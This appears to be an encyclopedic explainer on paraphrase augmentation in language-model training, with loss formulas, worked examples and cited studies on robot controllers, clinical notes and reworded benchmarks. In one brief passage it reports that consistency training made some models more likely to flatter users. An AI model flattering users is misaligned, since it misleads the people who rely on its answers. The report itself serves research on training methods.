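# Paraphrase augmentation and whether language models learn content or surface form

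## What paraphrase augmentation is and what it is meant to achieve

In paraphrase augmentation, a developer makes one or more reworded copies of an example in a language model's training set, keeps the target answer the same, and trains the model on the copies along with the original. Developers hope that a model trained on several wordings of the same content will learn the content rather than the wording. They apply the method to anything from a few hundred instructions to trillions of words of web text, and their reasons for using it only partly overlap.

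### How language models learn from text

A language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the numbers so that the tokens that actually come next get a higher probability. For a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the quantity to bring down, called the loss, is

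$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, consists of doing this over an enormous body of text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, describes 17.5 trillion tokens of general pretraining, then 570 billion in three shorter stages, two to lengthen the text the model can handle at once and one for reasoning. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, some developers add midtraining, which is more training on ordinary-looking documents chosen to give the model some particular knowledge or outlook. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

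Suppose a fine-tuning set contains this problem: a tank holds 60 litres and drains at 4 litres a minute; when is it empty? The target answer is 15 minutes. Training on the question $q$ and the answer $a$ lowers $-\log p(a \mid q)$. Dividing 60 by 4 would achieve that. So would recognising the opening words "A tank holds", if no other question in the set begins that way. The loss is equally low in both cases. Now add $K$ paraphrases of the question, all with the same answer, so that the loss becomes

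$$-\sum_{k=0}^{K}\log p(a \mid q^{(k)}).$$

A cue now helps with every copy only if every copy contains it. The opening words vary between copies, but the numbers 60 and 4 stay the same, and the word "tank" probably does too. This is a reason to expect the model to depend less on exact wording, but it doesn't guarantee it, because a large enough model could memorize each copy separately.

This kind of attachment does happen. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) gave each type of simple fact its own sentence structure and fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open models, on the results. The largest model they trained, with 13 billion parameters, got 94 percent of the facts right in the trained wording. It still scored 93 percent when antonyms replaced key words, so that the sentence no longer expressed the intended relation, but only 40 percent when facts of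 one type appeared in the sentence structure of another. The paper also highlights a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the grammar of "Where is Paris located?" but is meaningless. In the controlled experiment, such nonsense got the expected answer only 13 to 24 percent of the time, depending on the model's size, so the antonym result is better evidence.

Adding a single paraphrase of each training example can make a model much better at handling reworded text. In *RetiJev*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to grade eye disease from clinical notes. The first saw each case only in a standard wording, and the second also saw one paraphrase of each case. On new cases in the standard wording, the first scored 99.6 percent and the second 99.9 percent. When the language model that had written the training paraphrases reworded the test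 notes, the scores were 83.0 and 99.5 percent. When a language model with no part in the training data reworded them, the scores were 78.1 and 97.4 percent. The second model also had twice as many texts to learn from, which may account for some of its advantage.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) controls for the amount of training in a study of robot controllers that follow written instructions and had seen only one instruction for each task. Rewording the instruction lowered one controller's success rate by 38 points. The drop was still 32 points after extra training on the original instructions, but it disappeared after the same amount of extra training with paraphrases mixed in. The paraphrases in this comparison came from the training pool, so the result is weak evidence about wordings the controller had never seen.

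### Paraphrase, content and surface form

A paraphrase rewords a text but keeps its meaning, and so its correct answer. Content is what a text says or asks, and the correct answer depends on it. Surface form is the words, syntax, layout and format used to express the content, including capitalization. In *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), the accuracy of a model fine-tuned to sort texts into twelve topics dropped from 93 to 77 percent when the texts were in all capitals, while a simple classifier based on word counts stayed at 88 percent.

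Word overlap is a poor guide to whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which have the same meaning but no words in common. Conversely, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" use the same words but differ in meaning. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) presents 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, some of which are paraphrases and some not. Models trained on earlier datasets classified fewer than 40 percent of these pairs correctly.

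Sameness of meaning also comes in degrees. Linguists have no universally accepted definition of paraphrase, according to *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024), and many of them settle for approximate equivalence. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) list 25 operations that yield "quasi-paraphrases". One replaces an action with its possible future effect, as in "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube". When they made new pairs this way, annotators accepted 70 percent of them as paraphrases. That standard is far too loose for training data. The two sentences about Google support different answers to whether it owns YouTube, so a developer who added the second as a paraphrase of the first would be teaching a model a claim that isn't in the original.

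Whether two sentences count as paraphrases also depends on the task. Bhagat and Hovy treat "Chris is slim" and "Chris is skinny" as equivalent. That is harmless for a model that has to identify whom the sentence is about, but useless for one that has to judge whether the speaker is being kind, because tone is part of the content for that task.

### How developers make paraphrases

Machine paraphrasing is older than large language models. Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2013) published *PPDB*, a database of over 220 million English paraphrase pairs, most of them patterns and short phrases. Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, reviews early augmentation methods, including EDA, which swaps in synonyms and randomly inserts, exchanges or deletes words, so it can delete a "not". Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back, for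 instance from English to German to English, and keeps any differences this introduces. Later methods such as AugGPT prompt a chat model for several paraphrases of each example. All of these served mainly to enlarge small labelled datasets. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, January 2024) applied paraphrasing to pretraining text.

Maini and colleagues had a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) rewrite pages from C4, a large collection of web text, in four styles: easy enough for a toddler, like Wikipedia, terse and abstruse, or as questions and answers. The Wikipedia-style prompt asked for a paraphrase in "high-quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia". They then mixed rewritten and original text one to one, because a model trained only on clean prose might handle users' typos poorly. Pretraining on the mixture was about three times as fast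 as on C4 alone.

The prompts have since become stricter. *KItCAT* (2026) instructs the model to keep every fact, add nothing, and hold the length roughly constant while varying vocabulary, sentence structure and style. It uses nine style instructions to keep the copies from resembling one another.

A careful developer then adds a second check, because rewriting models do not reliably follow instructions. Liu and colleagues use an unusually strict one. They start from a structured list of clinical findings, from which a program computes the grade, and a language model turns the list into a note. A separate call to a language model then extracts the findings from the note, and they keep the note only if those findings match the original list exactly. A developer could filter rewrites of the tank problem the same way, discarding any from which the second model could not recover 60 litres, 4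 litres a minute and no inflow. For long documents, the developers of *Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese model, used a looser check. According to the cloud company DigitalOcean, their pipeline rewrites a document segment by segment and compares each new segment with its source.

Rewriting often shortens text and can lose information. Maini and colleagues capped their passages at 300 tokens because the rewriter often lost information in longer ones. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), documents averaged 1,243 tokens before rewriting and 708 after. Some of the lost text is padding. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model trained partly on web pages rewritten as textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. It reports that rewriting reduced 84 billion tokens to 73 billion, and attributes the reduction to the removal of repetition and chatter. Nobody seems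 to have checked how much of the lost text was content.

Varying the words can also conflict with keeping the meaning. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń, 2025) measured both on short Reddit comments. Its wording score runs from 0 (the same words) to 1 (no words in common), and a meaning score of 1 means identical meaning. Back-translation through the translation service DeepL scored 0.50 for wording and 0.87 for meaning, while paraphrases by GPT-4 scored 0.82 and 0.70. Back-translation by GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.96 and 0.15, which suggests that most of its output had little to do with the original. These scores are averages over crude comparisons and probably would not catch the YouTube pair.

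Variety in wording may not help much. Inoshita compared 11 augmentation methods on seven text-classification datasets and found almost no relation between how distinct the added texts were on the surface and how well the classifier performed. Performance was correlated with how faithfully the added texts kept to the pattern of their class. The setting is narrow, since some topics or emotions have far fewer examples than others, but the result suggests that counting distinct wordings is a poor way to measure success.

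### Rewriting the web and stretching a small dataset

Rewriting pretraining text is now routine. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, released 486 billion tokens of rewritten text, and they cite an earlier project, Nemotron-CC, that rephrased two trillion. Making what a model learns independent of wording is only one of the aims. Maini and colleagues credit their gains to cleaner text and to styles closer to those of the tests.

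The comparison by Niklaus and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained otherwise identical models on different data and averaged the scores over 12 benchmarks. Training on the unrewritten source, a selection of good web pages, gave a score of 11.8. Adding a Wikipedia-style restatement raised it to 13.1, still below the 13.8 from the best unrewritten collection. Turning the pages into tables with a question attached gave 14.8, and turning them into mathematical word problems with solutions gave 15.3. A word problem made from a web page is not a paraphrase of the page, so the largest gains in this literature are not evidence for paraphrasing itself.

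Yandex ran a more direct test, using encyclopedia pages known to contain the answers to a set of factual questions. After continued training on repeated copies of the pages, a model scored 59.5 percent on the questions. Adding rewrites raised the score by 4.6 points, and adding both rewrites and question-and-answer pairs raised it by 6.9.

The same report describes an error caused by similar wording. The pretraining data contained an ambiguous Russian question about crows laying eggs, with the number of eggs as its answer. When asked a similarly worded question about how long incubation takes, the model gave the number of eggs. After the developers reworded the question-and-answer data in various styles and contexts and trained on the result, the error no longer appeared in the examples they tried.

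In fine-tuning, people usually use paraphrase augmentation because they have too little data. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) describes a dataset of only 539 instructions, which a model could easily memorize. Using ten paraphrases of each instruction raised the trained model's score from 0.12 to 0.18 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. To check the paraphrases, the researchers gave them to a model in place of the original instructions and got about the same performance. This suggests that the paraphrases were good on average, but the check could have missed a few bad ones.

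### A draining tank and a billing error

A new version of a question can differ from the old one in several ways, and the tank problem is simple enough to show each difference separately.

| Version | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A tank holds 60 litres and drains at 4 litres a minute. When is it empty? | 15 minutes |
| Paraphrase | There are 60 litres of water in a tank, and 4 litres run out every minute. How long until none is left? | 15 minutes |
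| Other request form | Water in tank: 60 litres. Outflow: 4 litres a minute. Time to empty: | 15 minutes |
| Same template, new numbers | A tank holds 84 litres and drains at 6 litres a minute. When is it empty? | 14 minutes |
| Minimal edit | A tank holds 60 litres and drains at 4 litres a minute, while a tap adds 1 litre a minute. When is it empty? | 20 minutes |

The request form is the format in which someone asks for the answer, such as a question, a sentence to complete or an entry in a list. A template is a problem type with slots to fill, associated in memory with one way of solving it. A minimal edit is a small change to the text that changes the correct answer or the method needed. An example is adding a running tap to a problem about a draining tank, so that the tank loses only 3 litres a minute.

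A model that has learned to divide the first number by the second gets every version right except the one with the tap, where it answers 15. A model that has learned to output "15 minutes" whenever a text mentions a tank gets the original, the paraphrase and the other request form right, but fails on the new numbers and on the tap. Both models would pass a test made only of paraphrases. Both would also have a low loss on training data enlarged by paraphrases alone, since the answer to this problem never changes there. A model can therefore give the same answer when only the surface form changes, which researchers call invariance, even if it ignores much of the problem's content. And if the tank problem were a test question, a paraphrase of it in the training data could give the answer away, which is a form of contamination.

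The same variations apply when developers train models to behave in certain ways, although arithmetic can't settle the right answer there. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on a case in which a customer asks about a bill. The assistant finds that the company charged twice for one order, and in the target response it tells the customer. In the paraphrase, the customer asks the same thing in other words. In another version, nobody asks anything, and the assistant finds the double charge in a table while reconciling invoices with software tools. Honesty now requires it to decide to send a message. This version corresponds only loosely to a new request form, because acting through tools differs from replying in more than format.

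In the billing case that corresponds to the tap example, the extra charge belongs to another customer, and the usual explanation would reveal that person's name and purchases. The assistant should get the error corrected, and can say that there was one, without sharing the other customer's data. If it has learned only to tell customers everything it finds about a billing error, it will share that data.

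## Invariance to wording, and what can be mistaken for it

Training on paraphrases can produce a model that works out how long the water in the tank lasts, or one that answers "15 minutes" to every question. Writing out the training loss helps explain why.

### What a low loss guarantees

Suppose a generator, usually a language model with a prompt, turns a question $x$ into a paraphrase $x'$ with probability $q(x'\mid x)$. The target answer $y$ stays the same. Paraphrase augmentation then brings down the average

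$$L_{\text{aug}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x')\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, first over the questions in the training set and then over the paraphrases of each. A developer who makes ten copies of each question is estimating the inner average from ten draws.

A low average loss across wordings of a question guarantees that the model gives the same answer to most of them. Suppose the average loss is 0.01. The loss on a single wording exceeds 0.69 whenever the model gives the right answer a probability below one half. Losses are never negative, so at most 0.01/0.69 of the wordings, about 1.4 percent, can have a loss that high. The model favours the right answer on the other 98.6 percent, so two independently drawn paraphrases of the question get the same answer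 at least 97 percent of the time.

The guarantee covers only the wordings that $q$ produces, weighted by how often it produces them. If people write "60L tank, losing 4L/min, empty when??" and the generator never does, that wording has no weight in the average, and the guarantee places no limit on how the model answers it. A wording that comes up once in 10,000 draws hardly matters either, since even a loss as high as 10 adds only 0.001 to the average. The guarantee also concerns the average over all possible draws, while training uses a limited number of paraphrases, which a large model could memorize individually. Testing the model on new paraphrases from the same generator would reveal this.

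A low loss on one problem's paraphrases also doesn't measure how the model handles texts with a different meaning. The model only has to distinguish the plain tank problem from the one with the tap if the training set contains both, each with its own answer. Paraphrasing one problem can't produce the other, because it never changes $y$.

### Penalizing disagreement

A developer can also train for agreement directly, by adding a consistency term:

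$$C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{x',x''\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[d\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x'),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x'')\big)\Big].$$

Here $d$ measures how much the model's answer probabilities differ between two paraphrases of the same question, and is zero only when the probabilities are identical. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from predicting answers with one set of probabilities when the answers actually follow the other.

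The right answer $y$ doesn't appear in $C$, so a developer can use questions that nobody has answered. But $C$ also takes its lowest possible value if a model ignores the question and always gives the same probabilities $r$, because then $d(r,r)=0$ for every pair. This is true of a model that always answers "15 minutes" and of one that spreads its probability evenly over all answers.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training language models on relations between their answers, and they treat agreement across paraphrases as one case. They recommend keeping an ordinary loss alongside the consistency term "to prevent trivial solutions". In the notation used here, the combined quantity to bring down is

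$$L_{\text{aug}}(\theta)+\lambda\,C(\theta),$$

with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the second part.

How well the ordinary loss prevents trivial solutions depends on how much the right answers vary. If ten answers are equally common, a model that ignores its input can do no better than give each a probability of one tenth, which results in a high loss of $\log 10$, or about 2.3. But if every example has the same right answer, a model that ignores its input can bring both terms to zero. A fine-tuning set on honest billing would come close to this if the right response were always to tell the customer everything.

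Pres and colleagues also describe a stricter relation, equivariance, in which the answer should change in a particular way when the input does. For example, doubling the water in the tank should double the time. A developer can train for this without knowing any of the answers, but still needs labels, because a model that always answers "0 minutes" also satisfies the rule.

Invariance is therefore evidence of understanding only if the model is also sensitive to content, meaning that it changes its answer when the content changes in a way that matters. The new answer also has to be right, since a model that guessed at random would change its answers often.

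### Four learners and a draining tank

Four hypothetical learners all solve the original tank problem. The wording learner answers "15 minutes" to any text that begins with "A tank holds" and guesses otherwise. The template learner recognizes a draining tank in any wording and divides the volume by the outflow. The constant learner answers "15 minutes" to everything. The content learner works out how fast the tank is losing water and how long it will take to empty.

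| Learner | Original (correct: 15) | Paraphrase (15) | Other request form (15) | New numbers (14) | Tap added (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 15 | guess | guess | 15, wrong | 15, wrong |
| Template | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 15, wrong |
| Constant | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15, wrong | 15, wrong |
| Content | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 20 |

A test made of rewordings uses only the first three versions, which every learner except the wording learner answers correctly. Adding more paraphrases wouldn't distinguish the template learner from the content learner, because both give the same answer to every wording of a problem that fits the template. The constant learner fails the version with new numbers. The version with the tap is the only one in the table on which the template learner and the content learner differ.

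Training on the original problem and its paraphrases has the same limitation, since $L_{\text{aug}}$ does not favour the content learner over the template and constant learners. Adding the versions with new numbers and with a tap to the training data, each with its correct answer, would rule out those two learners.

One minimal edit isn't enough to tell a content learner from a template learner, though. A learner could have a second template for tanks with taps, in which it subtracts the inflow from the outflow before dividing. It would then answer 20 minutes, as the content learner does. But if the tap added 5 litres a minute, the learner would divide 60 by −1 and answer "−60 minutes", even though the tank would never empty. Researchers have built sets of mathematics problems perturbed in this way.

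A learner can also be too sensitive to changes in wording. If it is trained on many minimal edits, it might learn to change its answer whenever a clause is added, even one about the colour of the tank. A good test therefore includes rewordings that should not change the answer as well as edits that should.

### Robot controllers that barely read their instructions

Something close to the constant learner exists in practice. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* includes tests, on simulated household tasks, of OpenVLA-OFT, a robot controller that takes camera images and a written instruction. In one group of tasks, which involved fetching a named object, rewording the instruction lowered the success rate by only 1.6 points. But when the instruction named the wrong object, the controller still fetched the right one in 96 percent of attempts, because the scene was enough to identify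 the task.

In another group, ten different goals share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. On these tasks, the same controller lost 10.4 points when the instruction was reworded, and it never completed the original task when given the wrong instruction. If rewordings had been tested only on the object-fetching tasks, the controller's inattention to the instruction would have looked like robustness. But a small drop from rewording doesn't always mean inattention. Another controller, $\pi_{0.5}$, depended on the instruction for about two thirds of its success at fetching objects, and rewording did not measurably reduce that success.

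The main augmentation experiment used a weaker controller, the original OpenVLA, on ten tasks. Before augmentation, the controller behaved much like the wording learner. Replacing words with synonyms lowered its score by 15 points, and restructuring the sentence lowered it by 48. One of the researchers also judged whether each paraphrase still described the same task, and these judgements did not correlate with how much the paraphrase lowered the score.

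The researchers then trained this controller further on its old demonstrations, replacing the ten original instructions with 210 paraphrases. They trained a control version for the same number of steps with the original instructions. They tested both on the paraphrases from the training pool and on chattier ones, with polite phrases and filler words, that neither had seen. Each figure below is the percentage of 250 simulated attempts that succeeded.

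| Controller | Original instruction | Paraphrases in the training pool | Held-out paraphrases | Another task's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 2.4 |
| Control | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 | not tested |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 2.8 |

Augmentation removed the penalty for held-out paraphrases as well as for those in the training pool. The held-out penalty was 28 points before further training and still 26 in the control, so the improvement came from the variety of instructions. A second pair of training runs gave nearly the same results.

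The last column shows whether the controller still follows the instruction. The researchers gave it the instruction for a different task but scored it on the original one. The controller succeeded 2.8 percent of the time, almost the same as before augmentation, whereas one that ignored the instruction would have kept succeeding. This is a fairly demanding check, because the ten tasks involve the same objects and differ only in which of two black bowls the robot should pick up.

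The check doesn't rule out a controller similar to the template learner, one that sorts every instruction into one of ten known tasks and then carries out that task. Such a controller would pass every test in the table, because all ten instructions describe tasks that the controller had practised, with an average of 21 paraphrases each. The sorting isn't hard, since a simple program in the same study matched 89 percent of the held-out paraphrases for these tasks to the right original instruction by comparing three-letter sequences. Asking for something new and slightly different, such as putting the bowl beside the plate, would help show whether the controller works this way.

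The study contains some unplanned evidence on this point. One of the researchers checked 240 paraphrases by hand and judged that 78 changed the task, although a language model had approved them all. A controller that responded to these changes should do worse on those paraphrases, since success still meant completing the original task. The control lost 40 points on the task-changing paraphrases and 26 on the faithful ones, whereas the controller trained on paraphrases lost 2 points on the task-changing ones and gained 5 on the rest. The paraphrase-trained controller may have learned to treat real differences as rewording, or the human judge may have been too strict. With only one judge, the study can't show which explanation is right.

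### A smaller controller with 800 instructions

Other robot experiments support the basic effect. In *CoTinyVLA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a controller with only 0.9 billion parameters on 40 instructions, each with 20 paraphrases. During training, a paraphrase replaced the original instruction 80 percent of the time. They tested the controller under seven kinds of disturbance, including new camera angles, different lighting and reworded instructions.

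In a shorter training run without the paraphrases, the controller scored 74.6 percent on reworded instructions, compared with 86.9 percent in an otherwise identical run with them. Scores on the other six disturbances hardly changed. This suggests that paraphrases specifically reduce dependence on wording rather than making the controller better at everything. Extra training can't explain the difference, because the paraphrases replaced instructions and didn't add any training examples.

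The comparison is weak because Lee and colleagues trained each version once, did not check whether the paraphrases kept their meaning, and report no test with wrong instructions. Their fully trained controller also did much worse on the longest tasks, scoring 68.9 percent on reworded instructions against 94.8 percent for the best competing system. It scored 42.5 percent on the hardest rewordings of those tasks. Twenty paraphrases per instruction were evidently not enough when the robot also had to carry out a long sequence of actions correctly.

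### Eye notes and a difference of one haemorrhage

The eye-disease experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning on one wording created much of the small model's dependence on wording, and that paraphrases prevented it. Besides their two small models, they tested two general-purpose models that they had not trained on these notes. One scored 87 percent on the standard notes and 83 percent on notes reworded by an unfamiliar language model, and the other scored 93 and 92 percent. The small model trained on a single wording scored higher than both on the standard notes but lower than both on the reworded ones. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

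This experiment also requires more sensitivity than a set of paraphrased tank problems would, because Liu and colleagues chose many cases close to the dividing lines between grades. One patient might have 20 haemorrhages (spots of bleeding) in a quarter of the retina and another 21, and that single haemorrhage can change the grade. The small model trained with paraphrases scored 97.4 percent on the unfamiliar rewordings, which it couldn't have done if it had ignored the notes or only recognized the general type of case. The experiment lacks a score on matched pairs, which would show how often the model gets both sides of a dividing line right.

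A model can be accurate across different wordings and still miss a small change in content. Jev 1.13, a commercial general-purpose model, scored 92.7, 93.1 and 92.0 percent on the three sets of wordings, so rewording barely affected its accuracy. Yet it wrongly graded retinal disease as severe when only three of the four quarters of the retina had more than 20 haemorrhages, which is a minimal edit from a case where all four do.

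### Does explicit consistency training add anything?

The robot study also tested augmentation with a consistency term. Before further training, the controller's loss was 0.0002 on an original instruction and 2.68 on a paraphrase, and a symmetric version of the KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities was 6.62. Training with the term reduced this divergence to 0.06. But the penalty for paraphrases was 2.8 points, compared with 4.0 for the same mixture of original and paraphrased instructions without the term, a difference well within the noise. The success rate with another task's instruction, where lower is better, was 4.8 percent, slightly worse than the 2.8 percent for training on paraphrases alone.

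The formulas make this result unsurprising. If the model gives the right answer a high probability on nearly every paraphrase, its answers to different paraphrases already agree, so adding the consistency term changes little. The term should have more effect when labels are scarce or when the model still does poorly on some paraphrases after ordinary training.

Liu and colleagues used a variant for questions about diagnosis and treatment. During training, they keep a running average of the model's answer probabilities for each case, and pull its current answer towards that average when the previous version of the case was worded differently. This raised accuracy from 79.7 to 80.3 percent on treatment and related decisions, and from 65.9 to 68.9 percent on diagnosis, a gain of five questions out of 164. Liu and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the model relies more on the clinical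 evidence, but neither test compares different wordings of the same case, so the gains are weak support for that claim.

Consistency training can also work without labels. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) presents each question to a model in 4 to 15 formats, depending on the dataset. If the model gives the same answer for more than half of the formats, that answer becomes the training target for all of them. A second loss term pulls the model's probabilities for formats where it was less confident or gave a different answer towards those for the formats where it gave the majority answer most confidently. If there is no majority, the method skips the question.

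On 11 datasets, this raised a small model's agreement by 11.6 points, where agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen formats produce the same answer. The F1 score, a measure of correctness that accounts for both false alarms and misses, rose by 8.9 points on average. Both measures also improved on formats that Hejabi and colleagues had left out of training.

The averages hide a failure on WiC, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if a word has the same sense in two sentences. Training raised the model's agreement from 85 to 87 percent, but its F1 score fell from 11 to 10 out of 100. Its answers were consistent but poor, probably because it gave the same one to almost every question.

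Hejabi and colleagues warn that high agreement can come from a collapsed model that predicts a single label. On four datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, they found that the model's internal states for examples with the same correct answer had moved closer together, while those for examples with different correct answers stayed at least as far apart as before. This is good evidence against collapse on those four datasets, but it doesn't cover the datasets where the majority answer was least reliable.

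A majority vote across paraphrases is a good training target only if the model is already right on most wordings. The untrained robot controller was not right on most wordings. When the researchers gave it three paraphrases at each step and executed the action closest to the other two, it succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the original instruction. Training it towards that majority would have made its behaviour worse.

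The same technique can target more than wording. Pres and colleagues cite Irpan and colleagues (2025) among researchers who train models to give the same answer whether or not a prompt contains a biasing cue, such as the user's own opinion. These methods compare answers, internal activations or how often a behaviour occurs. A prompt with an added opinion isn't strictly a paraphrase, because it contains something new, but the opinion shouldn't affect a factual answer. Pres and colleagues also cite a case in which consistency training made models more likely to flatter, a risk that depends on what the model was like before training.

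### What machine-written paraphrases have in common

In the OpenVLA and eye-disease experiments, language models wrote both the training and test paraphrases. A held-out paraphrase is new to the model being tested, but it may still resemble the training paraphrases in ways that affect the results.

In the robot study, the generator was instructed to preserve every object reference, and OpenVLA-OFT scored 10.4 points lower with the resulting paraphrases on the tasks that share one scene. It scored about 33 points lower on the same tasks with paraphrases from the benchmark LIBERO-Para, which attributes most of that drop to changes in the words for objects. Augmentation eliminated the 10.4-point drop, but nobody has shown that it would eliminate the larger one. The paraphrases by Lee and colleagues vary the names of objects, for instance by calling a stove a cooktop, which may make them better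 training data.

Paraphrase augmentation can also leave a model sensitive to typing errors. After augmentation, the original OpenVLA still lost about 7 points on instructions with typos and odd capitalization, though this figure is statistically uncertain. No other kind of rewording left a noticeable penalty. The training paraphrases had contained no typos or odd capitalization.

Liu and colleagues went further by testing on notes written by a second language model from a different company. Accuracy was about 2 points lower on these notes than on those from the familiar generator, so the two models' styles differed a little. But their filter, which keeps the labels accurate by having a language model recover the findings from each note, also removes notes that are hard for a language model to interpret. Real clinical notes, which have gaps and private abbreviations, aren't filtered this way.

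Some evidence also suggests that language models share associations that people don't have. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Google's Gemma model an invented word that made it answer in a single sentence, then asked it for synonyms, one of which was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 43 sentences to 16. The same request to Gemini, another Google model, reduced its median response from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never encountered the invented word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

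This informal experiment used two models from one company and didn't involve paraphrase augmentation, but it is a reason to be careful when one language model writes the paraphrases and a related one approves them, as in the robot study. Both models may accept the same odd paraphrases as equivalent and overlook the same ordinary human phrasings. Writing and checking all the paraphrases for that study's 40 tasks cost $7.25, which helps explain why researchers use language models for this work. In listing the study's limitations, the researchers describe human-written instructions as the stronger test, but they have not yet collected any.

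## Testing a model with reworded questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and most benchmarks word each question in only one way. Researchers reword the questions to test how much a model's score depends on the wording. Accuracy usually falls by a few points, and some researchers suspect that the models had memorized the original questions. Memorization may explain the drop in particular cases, but the drop is weak evidence of it, because faulty paraphrases, rigid scoring and ordinary randomness can also lower accuracy.

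### What the measures count

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and then one paraphrase of each, getting 800 of the originals and 780 of the paraphrases right. The paraphrase gap, which is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the paraphrases, is 2 percentage points. But many more than 20 answers may have changed. If 50 went from right to wrong, 30 from wrong to right, and 10 from one wrong answer to another, the flip rate, which is the share of answers that change when the wording changes, is 9 percent.

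To judge whether 9 percent is a lot, the researcher needs to know how often answers change when the prompt stays the same. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and small differences in computation can change an answer even when the developer turns the randomness off. So the researcher runs the 1,000 original prompts a second time. If 80 answers change, the retest baseline is 8 percent, and rewording has added one percentage point, which is well within chance variation for a sample of this size. If 10 answers change, the baseline is 1 percent, and rewording is responsible for most of the 90 changes.

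Looking only at the questions that the model first got right overstates how much rewording hurts its accuracy. In the example, 50 of those 800 answers turn wrong, but some would also have turned wrong if the researcher had rerun the original questions. This count also leaves out the 30 answers that improved.

A researcher who has several paraphrases of each question can also report how much accuracy varies between them, for instance as the difference between the best and worst wording. A stricter measure, worst-case accuracy, counts a question as right only if the model answers every wording correctly. Adding wordings can lower this figure but never raise it. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 9 percent chance of changing an answer, about 61 percent of answers would change at least once, but only 9 percent would if every paraphrase changed the same answers. Worst-case figures from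 studies with different numbers of wordings are therefore hard to compare.

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 small open models on 200 medical questions, each with up to ten paraphrases that other models and a clinician had checked. On one of the two datasets, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters changed 7 percent of its answers when the questions were reworded. For 20 percent of the questions, it was right with some wordings and wrong with others. But the researchers had compressed the models to save memory. When they ran the same model uncompressed, the figures were 3 and 12 percent, so compression caused a large part of the apparent sensitivity to wording.

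Of these measures, only worst-case accuracy penalizes a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. The flip rate doesn't require known answers, so researchers can also use it for moral questions, where people may disagree about the right answer.

### How far accuracy falls

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, September 2025) tested 34 models, the strongest of them from 2024. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. On MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, 28 models scored lower when the wording varied at random, five scored about the same and one scored higher. Most models also lost accuracy on the other five benchmarks. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70 to 85 percent of questions, depending on the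 benchmark.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. This is partly because the models' average accuracy ranged so widely, from 24 to 87 percent, that losing a few points could reorder only models with similar scores.

Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, those that answered reworded questions more consistently tended to be less accurate. Four of the weakest had the same scores as one another on all six benchmarks, between 22 and 27 percent, as would happen if they all always picked the same option. They may be real examples of the constant learner that answers "15 minutes" to every question about a tank. Among larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together.

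Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, built a benchmark from questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered reliably in some wordings but not in others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each paraphrased questions from four existing benchmarks, which gave three wordings of each question, and Choi presented every wording with the answer options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama got all eight orders right for only one or two of the three wordings. About a third of the eligible questions qualified.

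Choi's measure, XParaCon, starts from a model's accuracy on each wording of a question. It takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies, averages this over the $n$ questions, and converts the result to a logarithm:

$$\text{XParaCon}=-\log_2\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{SD}_i\Big).$$

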